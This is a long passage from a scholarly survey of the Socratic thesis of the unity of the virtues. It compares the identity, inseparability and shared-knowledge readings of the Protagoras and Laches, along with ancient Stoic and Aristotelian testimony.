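Cooper (1998), in *The Unity of Virtue*, argues on more general grounds for something stronger than inseparability. If nobody can have one virtue without the others, some fact about the virtues must explain this, and he thinks we don't understand Socrates' position until we know what that fact is. Identity would explain it immediately, just as it explains why Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were always in the same room. But the virtues could also be inseparable because each, though distinct, requires the same wisdom.

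### How Taylor's and Irwin's versions differ from Penner's

C. C. W. Taylor, in his commentary on the *Protagoras* (1976), and Terence Irwin, in *Plato's Moral Theory* (1977), agree with Penner that the five names refer to one thing. They disagree with him about how to reconcile the other dialogues with this reading, and Irwin also reaches the conclusion by a different argument.

In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates suggests that piety is a part of justice, which seems to conflict with any identity reading. In 1973 Penner responded by dividing the dialogues into two groups. On his view, Socrates asks about real virtue, the state that explains how people act, in the *Laches*, *Charmides* and *Protagoras*. In the *Euthyphro* and *Meno*, he asks about virtue as ordinary people conceive it, and there he does look for what the words for the virtues mean.

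Taylor instead found support for identity in the *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro dodges the question of what the gods produce with human help. In an article on the end of the dialogue (1982), Taylor suggested that they produce good human souls, the one good thing they cannot produce without us. On this view, serving the gods consists in being good and making others good, so piety and justice can be the same state, called piety in relation to the gods and justice in relation to people.

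Irwin relies more heavily than Penner on the comparison between virtue and craft. He treats virtue as a craft that produces happiness, and he takes the hedonism of the *Protagoras* to be Socrates' own view, which gives this craft something definite to measure. If all five virtues aim at the same product and require the same expertise, there is little reason to count them as five crafts. A reader could accept this and still think Penner was wrong about the general. But someone who doubts that Socrates took the craft comparison literally, or that he was a hedonist, has more reason to resist Irwin's argument than Penner's.

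According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (1996), Irwin's later book *Plato's Ethics* bases its account of Socrates mainly on the *Laches*, *Charmides* and *Euthydemus*. Irwin treats the *Protagoras* as Plato's attempt to fill gaps in Socrates' theory. This makes his account depend more on the *Laches*, where the references to parts of virtue are hardest to explain away.

### Ariston of Chios

Ariston of Chios, an early Stoic of the third century BCE, held a view very like this one. None of his books survive, but Plutarch, a Platonist writing more than three centuries later, describes his position in *On Moral Virtue* (440e–441a).

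Ariston said that virtue is essentially one thing, which he called health, and that it has different names depending on what it deals with. It is prudence when it considers what to do and what to avoid, temperance when it regulates our desires, and justice when it concerns our dealings with other people. Similarly, someone might call sight "white-sight" when it looks at white things and "black-sight" when it looks at black ones. A knife is also the same knife whatever it cuts, and fire has the same nature whatever it burns.

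Just before this, Plutarch mentions Menedemus of Eretria, who also thought that virtue was one thing with many names and compared the names to "mortal" and "human being". Ariston's version is more informative, because it explains why people came to use several names. It is also closer to Penner's, since the names differ in meaning but refer to the same state. The change lies outside the soul, just as a knife stays the same whether it cuts bread or cheese. Readers who think that the virtues share one knowledge and differ in its application can also cite Ariston in support, and the two readings are very close here.

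It isn't clear when, on Ariston's view, a person has each virtue. Clement of Alexandria, a Christian writer of about 200 CE, reports the example of a drachma, which people call "the fare" when they give it to a ship's captain and "rent" or "taxes" when they use it in other ways. The historians A. A. Long and David Sedley object that a coin is a fare only while someone is paying with it, so Ariston can't explain why we call a man brave when he isn't using his courage. Cooper thinks this objection is so obvious that Ariston probably meant something else. On this reading, a wise man would be brave, just and temperate even while asleep, in the same way that a knife that can slice salami is a salami-cutter even in the drawer.

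Cooper also suggests that Ariston was developing the comparison with gold that Protagoras rejected. The Greek phrase at 329d is literally "the parts of gold", which could mean all the gold there is, the same stuff in different places such as Athens and Egypt, rather than the pieces of a single lump.

Devereux lists Malcolm Schofield's *Ariston of Chios and the Unity of Virtue* (1984) among the defences of the identity reading. Ariston's view shows that the idea of identity is ancient, rather than a modern one read back into Plato, but it is weaker evidence of what Socrates meant. The Stoics admired Socrates enormously, and Long's *Socrates in Hellenistic Philosophy* (1988) describes how the later Stoic Epictetus treated him as *the* philosopher. But Ariston lived more than a century after Socrates' death and may have known the thesis only from books, in which case he was interpreting Socrates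 much as we are.

### Aristotle's testimony

Aristotle is a better witness. He was born about fifteen years after Socrates died, but he spent some twenty years in Plato's school. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1144b18–30), he says Socrates was right to think the virtues require practical wisdom, but wrong to think they *are* practical wisdom.

Woodruff sets out the argument that identity readers can build on this:

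1. Aristotle himself held that the full virtues are inseparable.
2. He thought that Socrates' view of how the virtues are one was too strong.
3. If Socrates had held only that the virtues are inseparable, Aristotle would have had no reason to think this.
4. So Aristotle believed that Socrates held something stronger than inseparability.

("Full" matters in the first premise. Aristotle thought that people can be born with a tendency to be brave and without one to be just, but he did not count such natural tendencies as virtues in the full sense.)

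Premise 1 is secure, because Aristotle says a few lines later that whoever has practical wisdom will have all the virtues (1145a1–2). He still distinguishes practical wisdom from virtue of character. Sharples, in *The unity of the virtues in Aristotle, in Alexander of Aphrodisias*, cites Aristotle's remark that virtue gives us the goal and practical wisdom makes us do what leads to it. On this view, the two always occur together because each needs the other, and Aristotle rejects Socrates' view because it leaves only one of them.

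The argument supports "something stronger than inseparability", but that need not be identity. Aristotle uses plurals when he says that Socrates thought the virtues were all *forms* of practical wisdom, or *kinds* of knowledge. Someone could hold that courage is one kind of knowledge, that temperance is another, and that nobody can have either without the other. Aristotle would reject this view too, because it still makes virtue nothing but knowledge. Devereux cites the same passage for the claim that Socrates defined each virtue as knowledge, and adds that this could be a single type of knowledge or several.

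Aristotle may also have got his information from the *Protagoras*. If so, his testimony is evidence of how a very good reader understood the dialogue, not of what people who knew Socrates had told Aristotle about him.

### Replies to the passages about parts

Defenders of the identity reading still have to explain why Socrates elsewhere calls the virtues parts of virtue. Rudebusch considers this the basic problem for the reading and thinks they have no plausible reason to discount those passages.

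In the *Meno*, Socrates corrects Meno for saying that justice is virtue rather than *a* virtue. Woodruff points out that this warns Meno against answering with one item from his own list of virtues, and leaves open how different the items are. Suppose someone who believes that the morning star and the evening star are two planets is asked what a planet is, and answers "the morning star". We can tell him that by his own count there are others, although we know that both are Venus. This reading explains the correction at 73e well, but it is less convincing a few pages later (78d–e), where Socrates himself introduces "some other part of virtue".

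Woodruff suggests something similar about the *Euthyphro*. Piety differs from the rest of justice only in having to do with the gods, but the gods make no difference to how Euthyphro should treat his father, which is simply a question about justice. The two men's failure to say which part of justice piety is may therefore be the lesson of the dialogue.

Penner could set both dialogues aside, since on his account they concern only the popular idea of virtue. Wolfsdorf thinks this division of the dialogues is untenable. It fits the *Meno* especially badly, because Socrates argues there that virtue is knowledge (87b–89a), which is hardly what ordinary people meant by the word.

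The division does not help with the *Laches*, which Penner places in the same group as the *Protagoras*. Here an identity reader should say that Socrates' final argument is a reason to drop the premise that courage is a part of virtue. The definition of courage as knowledge is better supported than this premise, since Nicias bases it on something he has often heard from Socrates, and Socrates argues for almost the same definition in the *Protagoras*. On this reading, the general who wanted braver soldiers would have to make them just and temperate too.

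The identity reading seems to conflict with *Laches* 198a, where Socrates says that he calls courage, temperance and justice parts of virtue. Rudebusch, who thinks that all the virtues are one knowledge for Socrates, answers that Socrates encourages people to accept parts in order to expose their ignorance of virtue. That is possible, but it weakens the evidence for identity in the *Protagoras*, because if Socrates need not mean what he says at 198a, he need not mean what he seems to accept at 349b either. Devereux thinks that identity is the better reading of the *Protagoras*, but he finds none of the attempts to explain away the parts convincing, and concludes that on this reading the two dialogues contradict each other.

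## The reading that the virtues are distinct but inseparable

Gregory Vlastos took the passages about parts of virtue literally. In his 1972 article "The Unity of the Virtues in the *Protagoras*", he argued that for Socrates the five virtues are different things, each with its own definition, and are "one" only in the sense that anyone who has one of them must have them all.

Inseparability is a weaker claim than identity, but it is enough to make Protagoras wrong. He and Socrates disagree about whether a person can have one virtue without the others, from Protagoras' remark about brave but unjust men (329e) to his final concession about courage (360e). On Vlastos' reading, Socrates' answer is that a person cannot. Devereux thinks identity fits the *Protagoras* better, but mentions that one could see inseparability as the only view to which Socrates clearly commits himself.

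### Three ways of stating one doctrine

Vlastos finds three formulas in Socrates' opening questions and in his later restatement of them:

- *Unity*: the five names are names of one thing (329d, 349b).
- *Similarity*: the virtues are like one another and like virtue as a whole, as pieces of gold are (329d, 349c).
- *Biconditionality*: a person has one virtue if and only if that person has the others (329e).

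*The unity of the virtues in Aristotle, in Alexander of Aphrodisias* calls the article fundamental for separating the first formula from the third. But Vlastos thinks that Socrates is clarifying a single doctrine, and that the third formula states what the other two mean. He points out that Protagoras rejects all three formulas and never tries to accept one without another. This is better evidence of what Protagoras thinks than of what Socrates thinks, since things can always occur together without being alike, as the parts of a face do.

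The first two formulas are hard to believe if Socrates means them literally, which is a better reason to start from the third. Pieces of gold differ only in size, but courage is not a larger or smaller amount of piety. And if "justice" and "piety" named one thing, Socrates could hardly suggest to Euthyphro that piety is only a part of justice. The third formula is consistent with everything he says about parts.

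### Charity is kind

To get from the third formula to the other two, Vlastos has to read sentences like "justice is pious" in a special way. His model is St Paul's remark that charity is long-suffering and kind. Charity is not a person and cannot be kind, so Paul must mean that people who have charity are kind. According to Wolfsdorf, Sandra Peterson named such sentences "Pauline predications".

Vlastos originally applied the Pauline reading to "justice is just", which on this reading means that whoever is just is just. He thought that only people, and by extension such things as their actions and laws, could be just, so it would be nonsense to say that an abstract Form of justice is just. (Forms are the unchanging patterns, such as Justice itself, that Plato discusses in other dialogues.) Prior (1980), in *Relations Between Forms and “Pauline Predication” in Euthyphro 11e4-12d4*, notes that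 Vlastos extended the reading to sentences that join two different qualities, such as "justice is pious".

This explains the conversation at 330c–331c rather well. Both men immediately accept "justice is just", as they should if it is a trivial truth about just people. Protagoras hesitates over "whoever is just is pious", which is not trivial and goes against his recent claim that people can have one virtue without another.

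Mutual entailment then takes only a few steps:

1. Justice is pious. That is, for every person *x*, if *x* is just, then *x* is pious.
2. Piety is just. That is, for every person *x*, if *x* is pious, then *x* is just.
3. So, for every person *x*, *x* is just if and only if *x* is pious.
4. "Justice and piety are one" is a short way of stating step 3.

None of these steps implies that justice and piety are the same thing. They could be distinct but inseparable, like the two sides of a coin.

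If the same holds for every pair of virtues, then each of the five virtues is just, pious, temperate, brave and wise. The virtues are similar because all five adjectives are true of each. This is also how Vlastos understands the claim at 349b that five names apply to one thing. "Brown", "old" and "deaf" can all apply to one dog, though being brown is not being deaf. Similarly, "brave" and "pious" can both apply to justice, though courage is not piety.

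Vlastos writes that justice is "not only wise, but also temperate, brave, and pious". *Socratic Moral perfection and the Unity of Virtue* (2014), a short essay on his article, asks whether every just act must then display all five virtues. That would be a problem for this reading, because returning a borrowed jar is just but takes no courage. The essay answers that someone can have a virtue without showing it on a given occasion. The person who returns the jar must be someone who would be brave if there were danger.

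### Why each virtue keeps its own definition

Socrates wants a definition of courage to explain why brave acts are brave, and a definition that left out both danger and hardship would not seem to do this. At the end of the *Protagoras*, he defines courage as wisdom about what is and is not to be feared (360d), which nobody would offer as a definition of justice. Vlastos can therefore say that each virtue is a different form of knowledge, with its own subject.

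Defenders of the identity reading answer that knowledge of what to fear is the knowledge of good and bad, described differently, as the last argument of the *Laches* seems to show. Devereux objects that Socrates would then be arguing very ineptly in the *Protagoras*. By 358c the speakers have agreed that people choose correctly only if they know what is good and bad. Socrates could have concluded directly that courage is this knowledge, but he brings in fear and ends with a definition that seems to distinguish courage from the other virtues.

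Devereux adds that Aristotle and Xenophon, a soldier and writer who knew Socrates, both seem to regard the formula about fear as Socrates' definition of courage. Neither gives any sign that Socrates equated this knowledge with the knowledge of good and bad. But Xenophon also reports Socrates as saying that justice and every other virtue is wisdom, which sounds more like a claim that the virtues are identical.

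### How wisdom brings the other virtues with it

If the virtues are distinct, something has to explain why they never occur separately. According to *Socratic Moral perfection and the Unity of Virtue*, Vlastos holds that wisdom is both necessary and sufficient for each of the other virtues. A brave person must be wise, because wisdom is necessary for courage, and a wise person must be just, because wisdom is sufficient for justice. So every brave person is just, even if courage and justice have no direct connection.

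Socrates' arguments that boldness without sense is harmful suggest why wisdom might be necessary. The claim that it is also sufficient depends on his view of motivation. In the second edition of *Platonic Studies* (1981), Vlastos argues that everyone already desires the good, and desires other things only as means to it or parts of it. Devereux quotes him as saying that the power of knowledge is "its ability to inform, not to engender" this desire. Suppose that the treasurer of a temple wants what is good for him and knows that stealing the offerings would harm him more than poverty would. He will leave the offerings alone, which is both just towards the city and pious towards the gods. If thieves threaten him, he will also know whether giving in is worse than being hurt.

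Devereux finds this hard to reconcile with the passage where Socrates calls knowledge strong enough to rule over anger, pleasure and fear (352b–c). If people desire only the good, knowledge has nothing to overcome, and if knowledge supplies no motive force, it is odd to call it "strong". Vlastos could answer the second point by comparing knowledge to a rudder, which does not drive a ship but still determines where it goes. The first point is harder to answer, because Socrates seems to describe desires that oppose knowledge.

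### Chrysippus' many virtues

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the late third century BCE, held a similar view. According to David Sedley's *Stoicism* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), he thought that each of the four main virtues is a science with its own defining theorems, but also uses the theorems of the other three. He rejected Ariston's view that the virtues are one state of mind that people call by different names in different circumstances, and held that they differ as *qualities*, in the terms of Stoic metaphysics.

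The later anthologist Stobaeus preserved a summary of Stoic ethics that gives the main subject of each virtue. According to the translation in *Stobaeus on Stoic Ethics 4* (2023), prudence concerns appropriate acts, temperance concerns impulses, courage concerns standing firm, and justice concerns distributions. In *Stobaeus on Stoic Ethics 7* (2024), courage concerns "in the first instance" what one should endure and "in the second instance" the subjects of all the other virtues. The other three work in the same way, so whoever has one virtue has them all.

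On this reading, the virtues are roughly like medical specialties. A heart specialist has to know about kidneys, because some heart drugs can damage them, and a kidney specialist has to know about hearts. If each had to know all of the other's subject, nobody could be fully competent in one without being competent in the other. There would still be two specialties, because one would aim to treat the heart and the other the kidneys.

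Sedley suggests a practical reason for the view. Someone who is not also brave and temperate can hardly count as just, because threats or bribes might keep them from acting justly. In *Vitae philosophorum*, Diogenes Laertius cites a more theoretical reason from the first book of Chrysippus' *On Virtues*, that the virtues involve one another because they have common principles.

Panaetius, a Stoic of the following century, compared the virtues to archers shooting at one target marked with lines of different colours. Each archer aims to hit the target, one by hitting the white line and another by hitting the black. Likewise, every virtue aims at happiness and reaches it in its own way. The comparison illustrates how virtues with a single goal can differ, but not why they are inseparable, since one archer can shoot without the others.

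The Stoics also had to explain why so many people seem to have one virtue without the rest. They answered that these people have no virtue at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the knowledge that makes up courage extends even to logic and physics, because one cannot really know what to endure without knowing how people acquire knowledge and how nature works. Protagoras' brave but unjust men are then no longer counterexamples, but the thesis applies to hardly anyone, since the Stoics admitted that few people, if any, had ever reached this standard.

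Chrysippus' view suggests a reply to the argument that defeats Nicias in the *Laches*. He could accept that a brave person must know about all goods and evils and still deny that courage is the whole of virtue, because most of this knowledge belongs to courage only as support for knowledge of courage's own subject.

The contrast with Ariston is less sharp than it first looks. Plutarch, in *The Contradictions of the Stoics*, complains that Zeno, the founder of the school, called the virtues inseparable but different, then defined justice as prudence in distributing, as if there were only one virtue. He adds that Chrysippus criticized Ariston but defended Zeno. According to *Stobaeus on Stoic Ethics 9* (2024), the Stoics also held that every virtue is the same in *substance* as the leading part of the soul. One lump of wax can be both round and warm, though roundness is not warmth. Similarly,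 a Stoic could call courage and justice one when referring to the soul that has them, and two when referring to its qualities.

### Objections to Vlastos, and his replies

Devereux raises two objections from the text of the *Protagoras*. The first concerns Socrates' questions about names at 329d and 349b. Vlastos agrees that "all names of the same single thing" at 329d means identity, and concludes that Socrates does not believe it. He thinks Socrates does believe the similar-sounding claim at 349b, which Vlastos reads as applying the names to one thing only in the Pauline way. But Socrates presents the later question as a repeat of the first (349b–c), so if he accepts the claim at 349b, he seems to accept identity.

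Irwin had already made a similar point, and Vlastos answered him and Taylor at length in the second edition of *Platonic Studies*. He argued from the *Meno* and the *Laches* that Socrates standardly holds that virtue has distinct parts, so he cannot mean to identify them in the *Protagoras*. He also maintained that Socrates favours the comparison with gold, in which the pieces are many. The first reply gives a good reason to look for another meaning at 349b, provided that Socrates holds the same view in all these dialogues, but it does not show that the words mean something different there from what they meant at 329d. The second reply is weaker, because Socrates offers the comparison without endorsing it.

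The second objection is that Socrates never draws a conclusion that follows directly on Vlastos' reading. If "justice is pious" and "piety is just" are Pauline predications, they imply that justice and piety are one, in Vlastos' sense. Socrates would then have no reason to hedge, as he does at 331b and again at 333b, where he calls the two "almost the same". Vlastos replies that defenders of identity also have to explain why Socrates never argues that justice *is* piety, but this does not explain why Socrates hedges.

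Vlastos could have said more about 333b. Devereux writes that Protagoras had agreed that justice is pious and piety just, but Protagoras only offered to let Socrates assume it, and Socrates refused. Socrates may therefore say "almost" because they never settled the point. This explanation does not work for 331b, where he hedges while giving his own answer, before Protagoras has raised any difficulty.

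Other critics object to the Pauline reading itself. Just before the exchange about justice and piety, Socrates asks whether justice is *something*, and then whether this thing is just. Wolfsdorf agrees with several earlier scholars that "justice" therefore refers to a thing and is not a way of talking about all just people. He also points out that Plato's usual words for Forms do not occur in the *Protagoras*, so Vlastos' worry about calling a Form just need not arise. If justice is a state of the soul, calling it just is at least less strange, since, as Jerome Wakefield observed, people often speak of just intentions and cowardly fears.

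The Pauline reading also weakens Socrates' argument. On this reading, "piety is unjust" means that all pious people are unjust. One person who is both pious and just would be enough to refute that, but not to prove that all pious people are just.

Vlastos could give up Pauline predication and still hold that the virtues are distinct but inseparable, because what Protagoras asserts at 329e and concedes at 360e does not depend on it. But he would need another explanation of how five names can apply to one thing.

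## The reading that one knowledge underlies different virtues

Penner has trouble with the passages in which Socrates calls the virtues parts of virtue, and Vlastos has trouble with those in which Socrates seems to treat them as one thing. Several scholars have tried to accept both sets of passages by holding that the virtues share one essence, or one body of knowledge, but differ in some other respect. Socrates could then truthfully say that courage is the same as virtue and also a part of it.

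It is hard to say in what other respect the virtues differ. If they differ a lot, someone could presumably have one without another. If they hardly differ, this view differs from Penner's only in applying the word "part" more freely.

### Gold in several ingots

Woodruff proposed in 1976 that the virtues are one in essence and differ only in their accidents. A Socratic definition states the essence of a thing, and the thing's accidents are whatever else is true of it. Socrates relies on this distinction in the *Euthyphro* (11a–b) when he rejects "being loved by the gods" as a definition of piety.

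Woodruff applies the distinction to the comparison with gold. Ingots differ in size and shape, but the answer to "What is it?" is the same for each. He cites Plato's *Timaeus* (50a–b), where someone keeps moulding gold into new shapes. If anyone points to a golden triangle and asks what it really is, the answer is "gold". Woodruff reads the bees in the *Meno* the same way.

If courage and piety are like the ingots, each is the knowledge of good and bad, with accidental features of its own, such as piety's connection to the gods. The two are separate parts of virtue, but they have the same definition. This would explain why Socrates and his companions never find a definition that fits only courage or only piety. Woodruff admits that the view is radical.

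On Penner's reading, courage and piety are one thing, as epilepsy and the Sacred Disease are. On Woodruff's, they are more like two ingots of the same gold. This makes it harder to explain why they never occur separately, since one ingot can be removed without the other. It is also unclear what the two ingots would correspond to in a person, who presumably has only one knowledge of good and bad. If courage is that knowledge in relation to danger, and piety is the same knowledge in relation to the gods, then Ariston's comparison to a single knife that cuts different things fits better than the comparison to gold.

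### The argument against Nicias again

Rudebusch (2011) objected that Socrates' refutation of Nicias in the *Laches* also works against Woodruff, and he repeats the objection in *The Unity of Virtue, Ambiguity, and Socrates' Higher Purpose*. He distinguishes "courage-itself", which is the essence, from "courage-in-ingots", which is the essence together with its accidents. The argument then runs:

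1. Courage-in-ingots is only a part of virtue (Woodruff's view).
2. Courage-in-ingots is the knowledge of future goods and evils (199b).
3. The knowledge of future goods and evils is the knowledge of all goods and evils (198d–199c).
4. The knowledge of all goods and evils is the whole of virtue (199d–e).
5. So courage-in-ingots is the whole of virtue, which contradicts step 1.

The argument works for any sense of "courage" in which courage simply is knowledge of a limited range of goods and evils, because step 3 expands that range to cover everything. It therefore does not depend on gold.

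Vlastos tried to block step 3. He thought Socrates was entitled to say only that knowing future goods and evils *requires* knowing all goods and evils. A translator of Greek has to know the Greek alphabet, but knowing how to translate is not the same as knowing the alphabet. Woodruff answers that Socrates more naturally means that knowing future goods and evils is the same knowledge as knowing all goods and evils, which would make the argument valid. Vlastos' alternative would make sense if knowledge were only a disposition to behave in certain ways, so that different behaviour meant different knowledge, but Woodruff sees no reason to think Socrates understood knowledge that way.

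Woodruff therefore needs another reply to Rudebusch, and he can find one in step 2. "Gold" correctly answers the question "What is the golden triangle?", but the triangle and the gold are not identical, because melting destroys only the triangle. Similarly, Woodruff can say that knowledge is the *essence* of courage-in-ingots without saying that courage-in-ingots is nothing more than knowledge. This is a good reply, but it implies that Socrates and Nicias had no contradiction to worry about at the end of the *Laches*, because courage could have the whole of virtue as its essence and still be a part of virtue.

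### One skill with several uses

In *Socratic Virtue as the Parts of Itself* (1984), Michael Ferejohn takes the parts of virtue to be parts of one knowledge. This use of "part" is fairly literal, since a subject such as medicine has parts. But the parts of virtue can't be related like first aid and surgery, because many people learn first aid without learning surgery. They would have to be more like knowing what buying is and knowing what selling is, which nobody can learn separately. Other scholars count Ferejohn as a defender of identity, so the boundary between the two readings is not sharp.

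Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith develop Ferejohn's idea in *Socratic Moral Psychology* (2010). According to a 2011 review in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, they think every virtue is a power to tell good from bad, and that this power is a form of knowledge. They explain how one knowledge can be several virtues by comparing it to triangulation, the method of finding a distance by measuring angles.

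Surveying and navigation are different activities, but Brickhouse and Smith say that the knowledge of triangulation used in both is the same. Suppose a surveyor wants to find the distance to a tower across a river. She marks out a 100-metre line on the near bank, at a right angle to the direction of the tower from one end. If the angle between the line and the tower is 45 degrees at the other end, the triangle has two equal sides, so the tower is 100 metres from the first end. A navigator can use the same geometry to find how far a ship is from a lighthouse.

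They also use the comparison to explain how one virtue can be part of another. Navigating a harbour is one kind of coastal navigation, so one application of triangulation can be part of another. Piety could be part of justice in this way, as Socrates suggests to Euthyphro. They also say Nicias gave in too soon. He could have answered that the knowledge in his definition is the whole of virtue, and that it counts as courage when people apply it in a distinctive way to some goods and evils.

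The art of measurement in the *Protagoras* fits this idea well. In a comment on Pakaluk's *Forms of Knowledge* (2005), an anonymous reader suggests that we name the skill after whatever is most prominent in the calculation. We call it courage when that is the fear of death, and justice when it is the temptation to cheat someone. A soldier holding the line does nothing noticeably temperate, but he would use the same skill to resist an improper pleasure later.

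Rudebusch objects to the comparison with triangulation. Besides geometry, a navigator needs to know the local time, the positions of the stars, and how to use an astrolabe (an instrument for measuring the height of a star) on a rolling deck. A surveyor needs to know how to read maps and use a theodolite, a telescope that measures angles. If courage is related to virtue as navigation is to triangulation, courage must include more knowledge than virtue does. Virtue would then be a part of courage, but Brickhouse and Smith need courage to be a part of virtue.

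He is right about navigation, and the extra knowledge would cause another problem he doesn't mention. If courage required knowledge that justice did not, a person could be just without being brave. Comparing the virtues to splitting a bill and doubling a recipe would avoid this problem, provided both tasks need only arithmetic. Brickhouse and Smith could then say that courage needs no knowledge beyond the knowledge of good and bad. A soldier also has to notice that the enemy is behind him, but Nicias had already left facts of that kind to other experts.

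The safer comparison still does not make courage a part of virtue. Splitting a bill is a use of arithmetic, but few people would call it a part of arithmetic.

### Powers and deeds

Brickhouse and Smith explain the parts another way, starting from Socrates' definition of quickness as a power (*Laches* 192a–b). Someone who runs fast and talks fast uses the same power in both, but the running and the talking are different. As Rudebusch understands them, they think "courage" is ambiguous. When Socrates calls courage the whole of virtue, he means the power, and when he calls it a part, he means brave deeds, which are only some of the deeds that virtue produces.

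Rudebusch tests this against the passage where Socrates first calls courage a part of virtue (190b–e). Socrates speaks there of virtue becoming present in the sons' souls and of how someone might acquire it, and he says the same of courage. This language fits powers, which people can acquire and have in their souls, but not deeds, which people do. A page later, Socrates explicitly asks Laches which power courage is (192b).

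Rudebusch also mentions that Socrates points out several ambiguous words in the *Euthydemus*. He gives no such warning in the *Laches*.

These are convincing reasons to deny that "courage" means brave deeds at 190b–e, but it is not clear that Brickhouse and Smith said it did. In the sentences Rudebusch quotes, they say that we might distinguish the virtues by what they accomplish, and he inserts the word "deeds" in square brackets. They may mean that "courage" always refers to the power and that we name the power after one of the things it does. Similarly, if one parent wants a child to be able to read stories and another wants a child to be able to read road signs, both are asking for the same ability, not for an act of reading.

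A passage in the *Republic* (477c–d) provides some evidence against this version. Socrates says there that he distinguishes powers by what they are directed at and what they accomplish. If courage and justice accomplish different things, they should be different powers. Brickhouse and Smith could answer that they accomplish the same thing if we describe it generally enough. Socrates describes quickness in this general way, as doing a lot in a short time, which covers both running fast and talking fast.

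### Species of wisdom

Samuel Rickless thinks Vlastos and Penner both overcomplicated the thesis. In *Socrates' moral intellectualism* (1998), he argues that the main claim of the *Protagoras* is only that each virtue is a kind of knowledge. Carpentry and medicine, for example, are both knowledge, but they are different kinds. According to Pakaluk's summary in *Unity of the Virtues in the Protagoras* (2005), Rickless takes courage, temperance, justice and piety to be species of wisdom, which consists of all four together. He supports this with passages in the *Meno* (87c–88d) and *Republic* (505b) where he thinks Socrates uses "knowledge" as shorthand for "a form of knowledge".

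This reading fits the description of the virtues as parts, because Plato sometimes calls a species a part. For example, in the *Euthyphro* piety is the part of justice that concerns the gods. The reading also explains why Socrates hedges about whether justice and piety are identical, since on this reading they are two species of the same knowledge and so are very alike but not identical. Rickless adds that Socrates prefers the comparison with gold because things that are all knowledge of good and bad resemble each other very closely.

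Pakaluk objects that the shorthand does not settle the question. Even if each virtue is a *form* of knowledge, all the names could refer to the same form. He also points out that Socrates lists wisdom alongside the other virtues at 330b and 349b, which is odd if wisdom is the whole that they make up. Rickless replies that Socrates is asking about Protagoras' view in both places, and that Socrates' own list at 361b contains only justice, temperance and courage. This works for 330b, but at 349b Socrates includes wisdom among the five names he asks about, whichever answer Protagoras gives. Still, Cooper notes that Socrates uses *sophia* loosely in the dialogue, sometimes for one of the virtues and sometimes for the knowledge he identifies with all of them.

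Pakaluk also asks how one species of knowledge could have the quality that distinguishes another. Horses and humans are both species of animal, but horses are not human, so he asks why justice would be pious. Rickless answers with an example from Plato's *Parmenides*: Being and Oneness are different Forms, yet Being is one and Oneness has being. Pakaluk accepts that some kinds behave like this but doubts that justice and piety do, if they differ precisely in what they are knowledge of.

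The greatest difficulty is saying how the species differ. Rickless suggests that temperance is knowledge of what is good and bad *for oneself*, and that courage is knowledge of *future* goods and evils. But a drinker's hangover tomorrow is both a future evil and bad for the drinker, so it falls under both virtues. Pakaluk thinks that temperance and courage in the *Protagoras* are plainly the same skill of weighing pleasures and pains. Rickless's definition of courage is also the one that Socrates expands in the *Laches*. It seems that knowledge of what is good for oneself could be expanded in the same way, since a doctor uses the same medical knowledge to treat herself and her patients.

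Xenophon's Socrates draws clearer boundaries between the virtues. In the *Memorabilia* (4.6), piety is knowledge of what is lawful in dealing with the gods, and justice is knowledge of what is lawful in dealing with people. But a priest could easily know the first set of laws and not the second. People often have one species of knowledge without another, so Rickless needs some further reason why a brave person must also be just. Vlastos' view that knowing future goods and evils requires knowing all other goods and evils would give him one, and would also let him resist Rudebusch's argument.

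The argument that folly has only one opposite raises another objection. Rod Jenks, commenting on Pakaluk's summary, observes that if this argument works, it proves that temperance *is* wisdom and not merely a kind of wisdom. Socrates does conclude that the two are one thing (333b). Rickless has to read this as shorthand too, although the argument does not allow for the missing words.

### Two questions about virtue

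Clark (2015), in *Socrates, the primary question, and the unity of virtue*, distinguishes two ways to understand Socrates' question "What is courage?" It can be a request for an account of the essence (*ousia*) of courage, which requires investigating concepts, or a question about the power (*dynamis*) that brave people have, which requires investigating psychology. Clark argues that the virtues are the same thing psychologically but parts of a single whole conceptually. Similarly, a triangle with three equal sides is also one with three equal angles, but "equal sides" and "equal angles" are different concepts, and someone could understand one before the other.

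This resembles Penner's division of the dialogues, but Clark does not have to say that Socrates is discussing popular opinion whenever he mentions parts of virtue, because the essence of virtue is a legitimate subject for Socrates to investigate.

At 349b, Socrates asks whether each of the five names has its own *ousia* and its own *dynamis* or whether all five belong to one thing. Rudebusch objects that Clark must, implausibly, read this as asking whether the names differ in both meaning and reference. That does sound more like a modern philosopher than like Socrates. But the reading helps Clark, because it would let Socrates deny that the names refer to different things while accepting that they differ in meaning.

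The *Laches* is harder for Clark. He classes it with the *Protagoras* as an investigation of the psychological state, and he holds that the virtues have no parts psychologically. Yet Socrates says more plainly here than in any other dialogue that they are parts. Clark would have to reply, as Penner could, that the argument with Nicias gives us a reason to stop calling them parts.

Rudebusch thinks that his argument from the *Laches* also defeats a related proposal by Jörg Hardy, who holds that "courage" and "virtue" apply to the same thing but differ in meaning. The argument seems insufficient, because showing that two concepts apply to the same knowledge does not show that they are the same concept. When Oedipus speaks, for example, "Jocasta" and "my mother" refer to the same woman but differ in meaning. The conversation about the two fathers provides a better objection to both Clark and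 Hardy, because the fathers want their sons to acquire a part of virtue and would not be satisfied with a concept.

### Which versions survive

The argument against Nicias is a serious problem for any version on which courage is knowledge of a limited range of goods and evils. Rickless' reading therefore fails unless Vlastos was right about step 3. The conversation at 190b–e counts against parts that are not states of the soul, such as deeds or concepts, at least if Socrates means what he says there. (Rudebusch himself thinks that he is testing Laches.)

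Woodruff's reading avoids both problems, and so does the version of Brickhouse and Smith's on which we name one power after the different things it accomplishes. On both readings, the brave person has the whole knowledge of good and bad, and "courage" picks it out by its accidents or by one of its uses. But this is very close to Penner's view of the brave person's soul. They disagree with Penner mostly about whether Socrates could naturally call such a thing a part.

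The dialogues give mixed evidence on this point. Socrates suggests to Laches that a part of virtue would be easier to examine than the whole, which would be strange if the part were the whole knowledge under a narrower name. But he also tells Meno that nobody can know a part of virtue without knowing virtue itself, as we should expect if every part has the same essence.

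## Whether Socrates holds one consistent view

Most of the scholars discussed so far look for a single doctrine that fits the *Protagoras*, the *Laches* and the *Meno*. Vlastos had a reason to expect one in his principle, quoted in *Trials of Reason* (Wolfsdorf 2008), that Plato lets Socrates say only what Plato believed at the time of writing. On this principle, Socrates should say the same thing in two dialogues unless Plato changed his mind between them.

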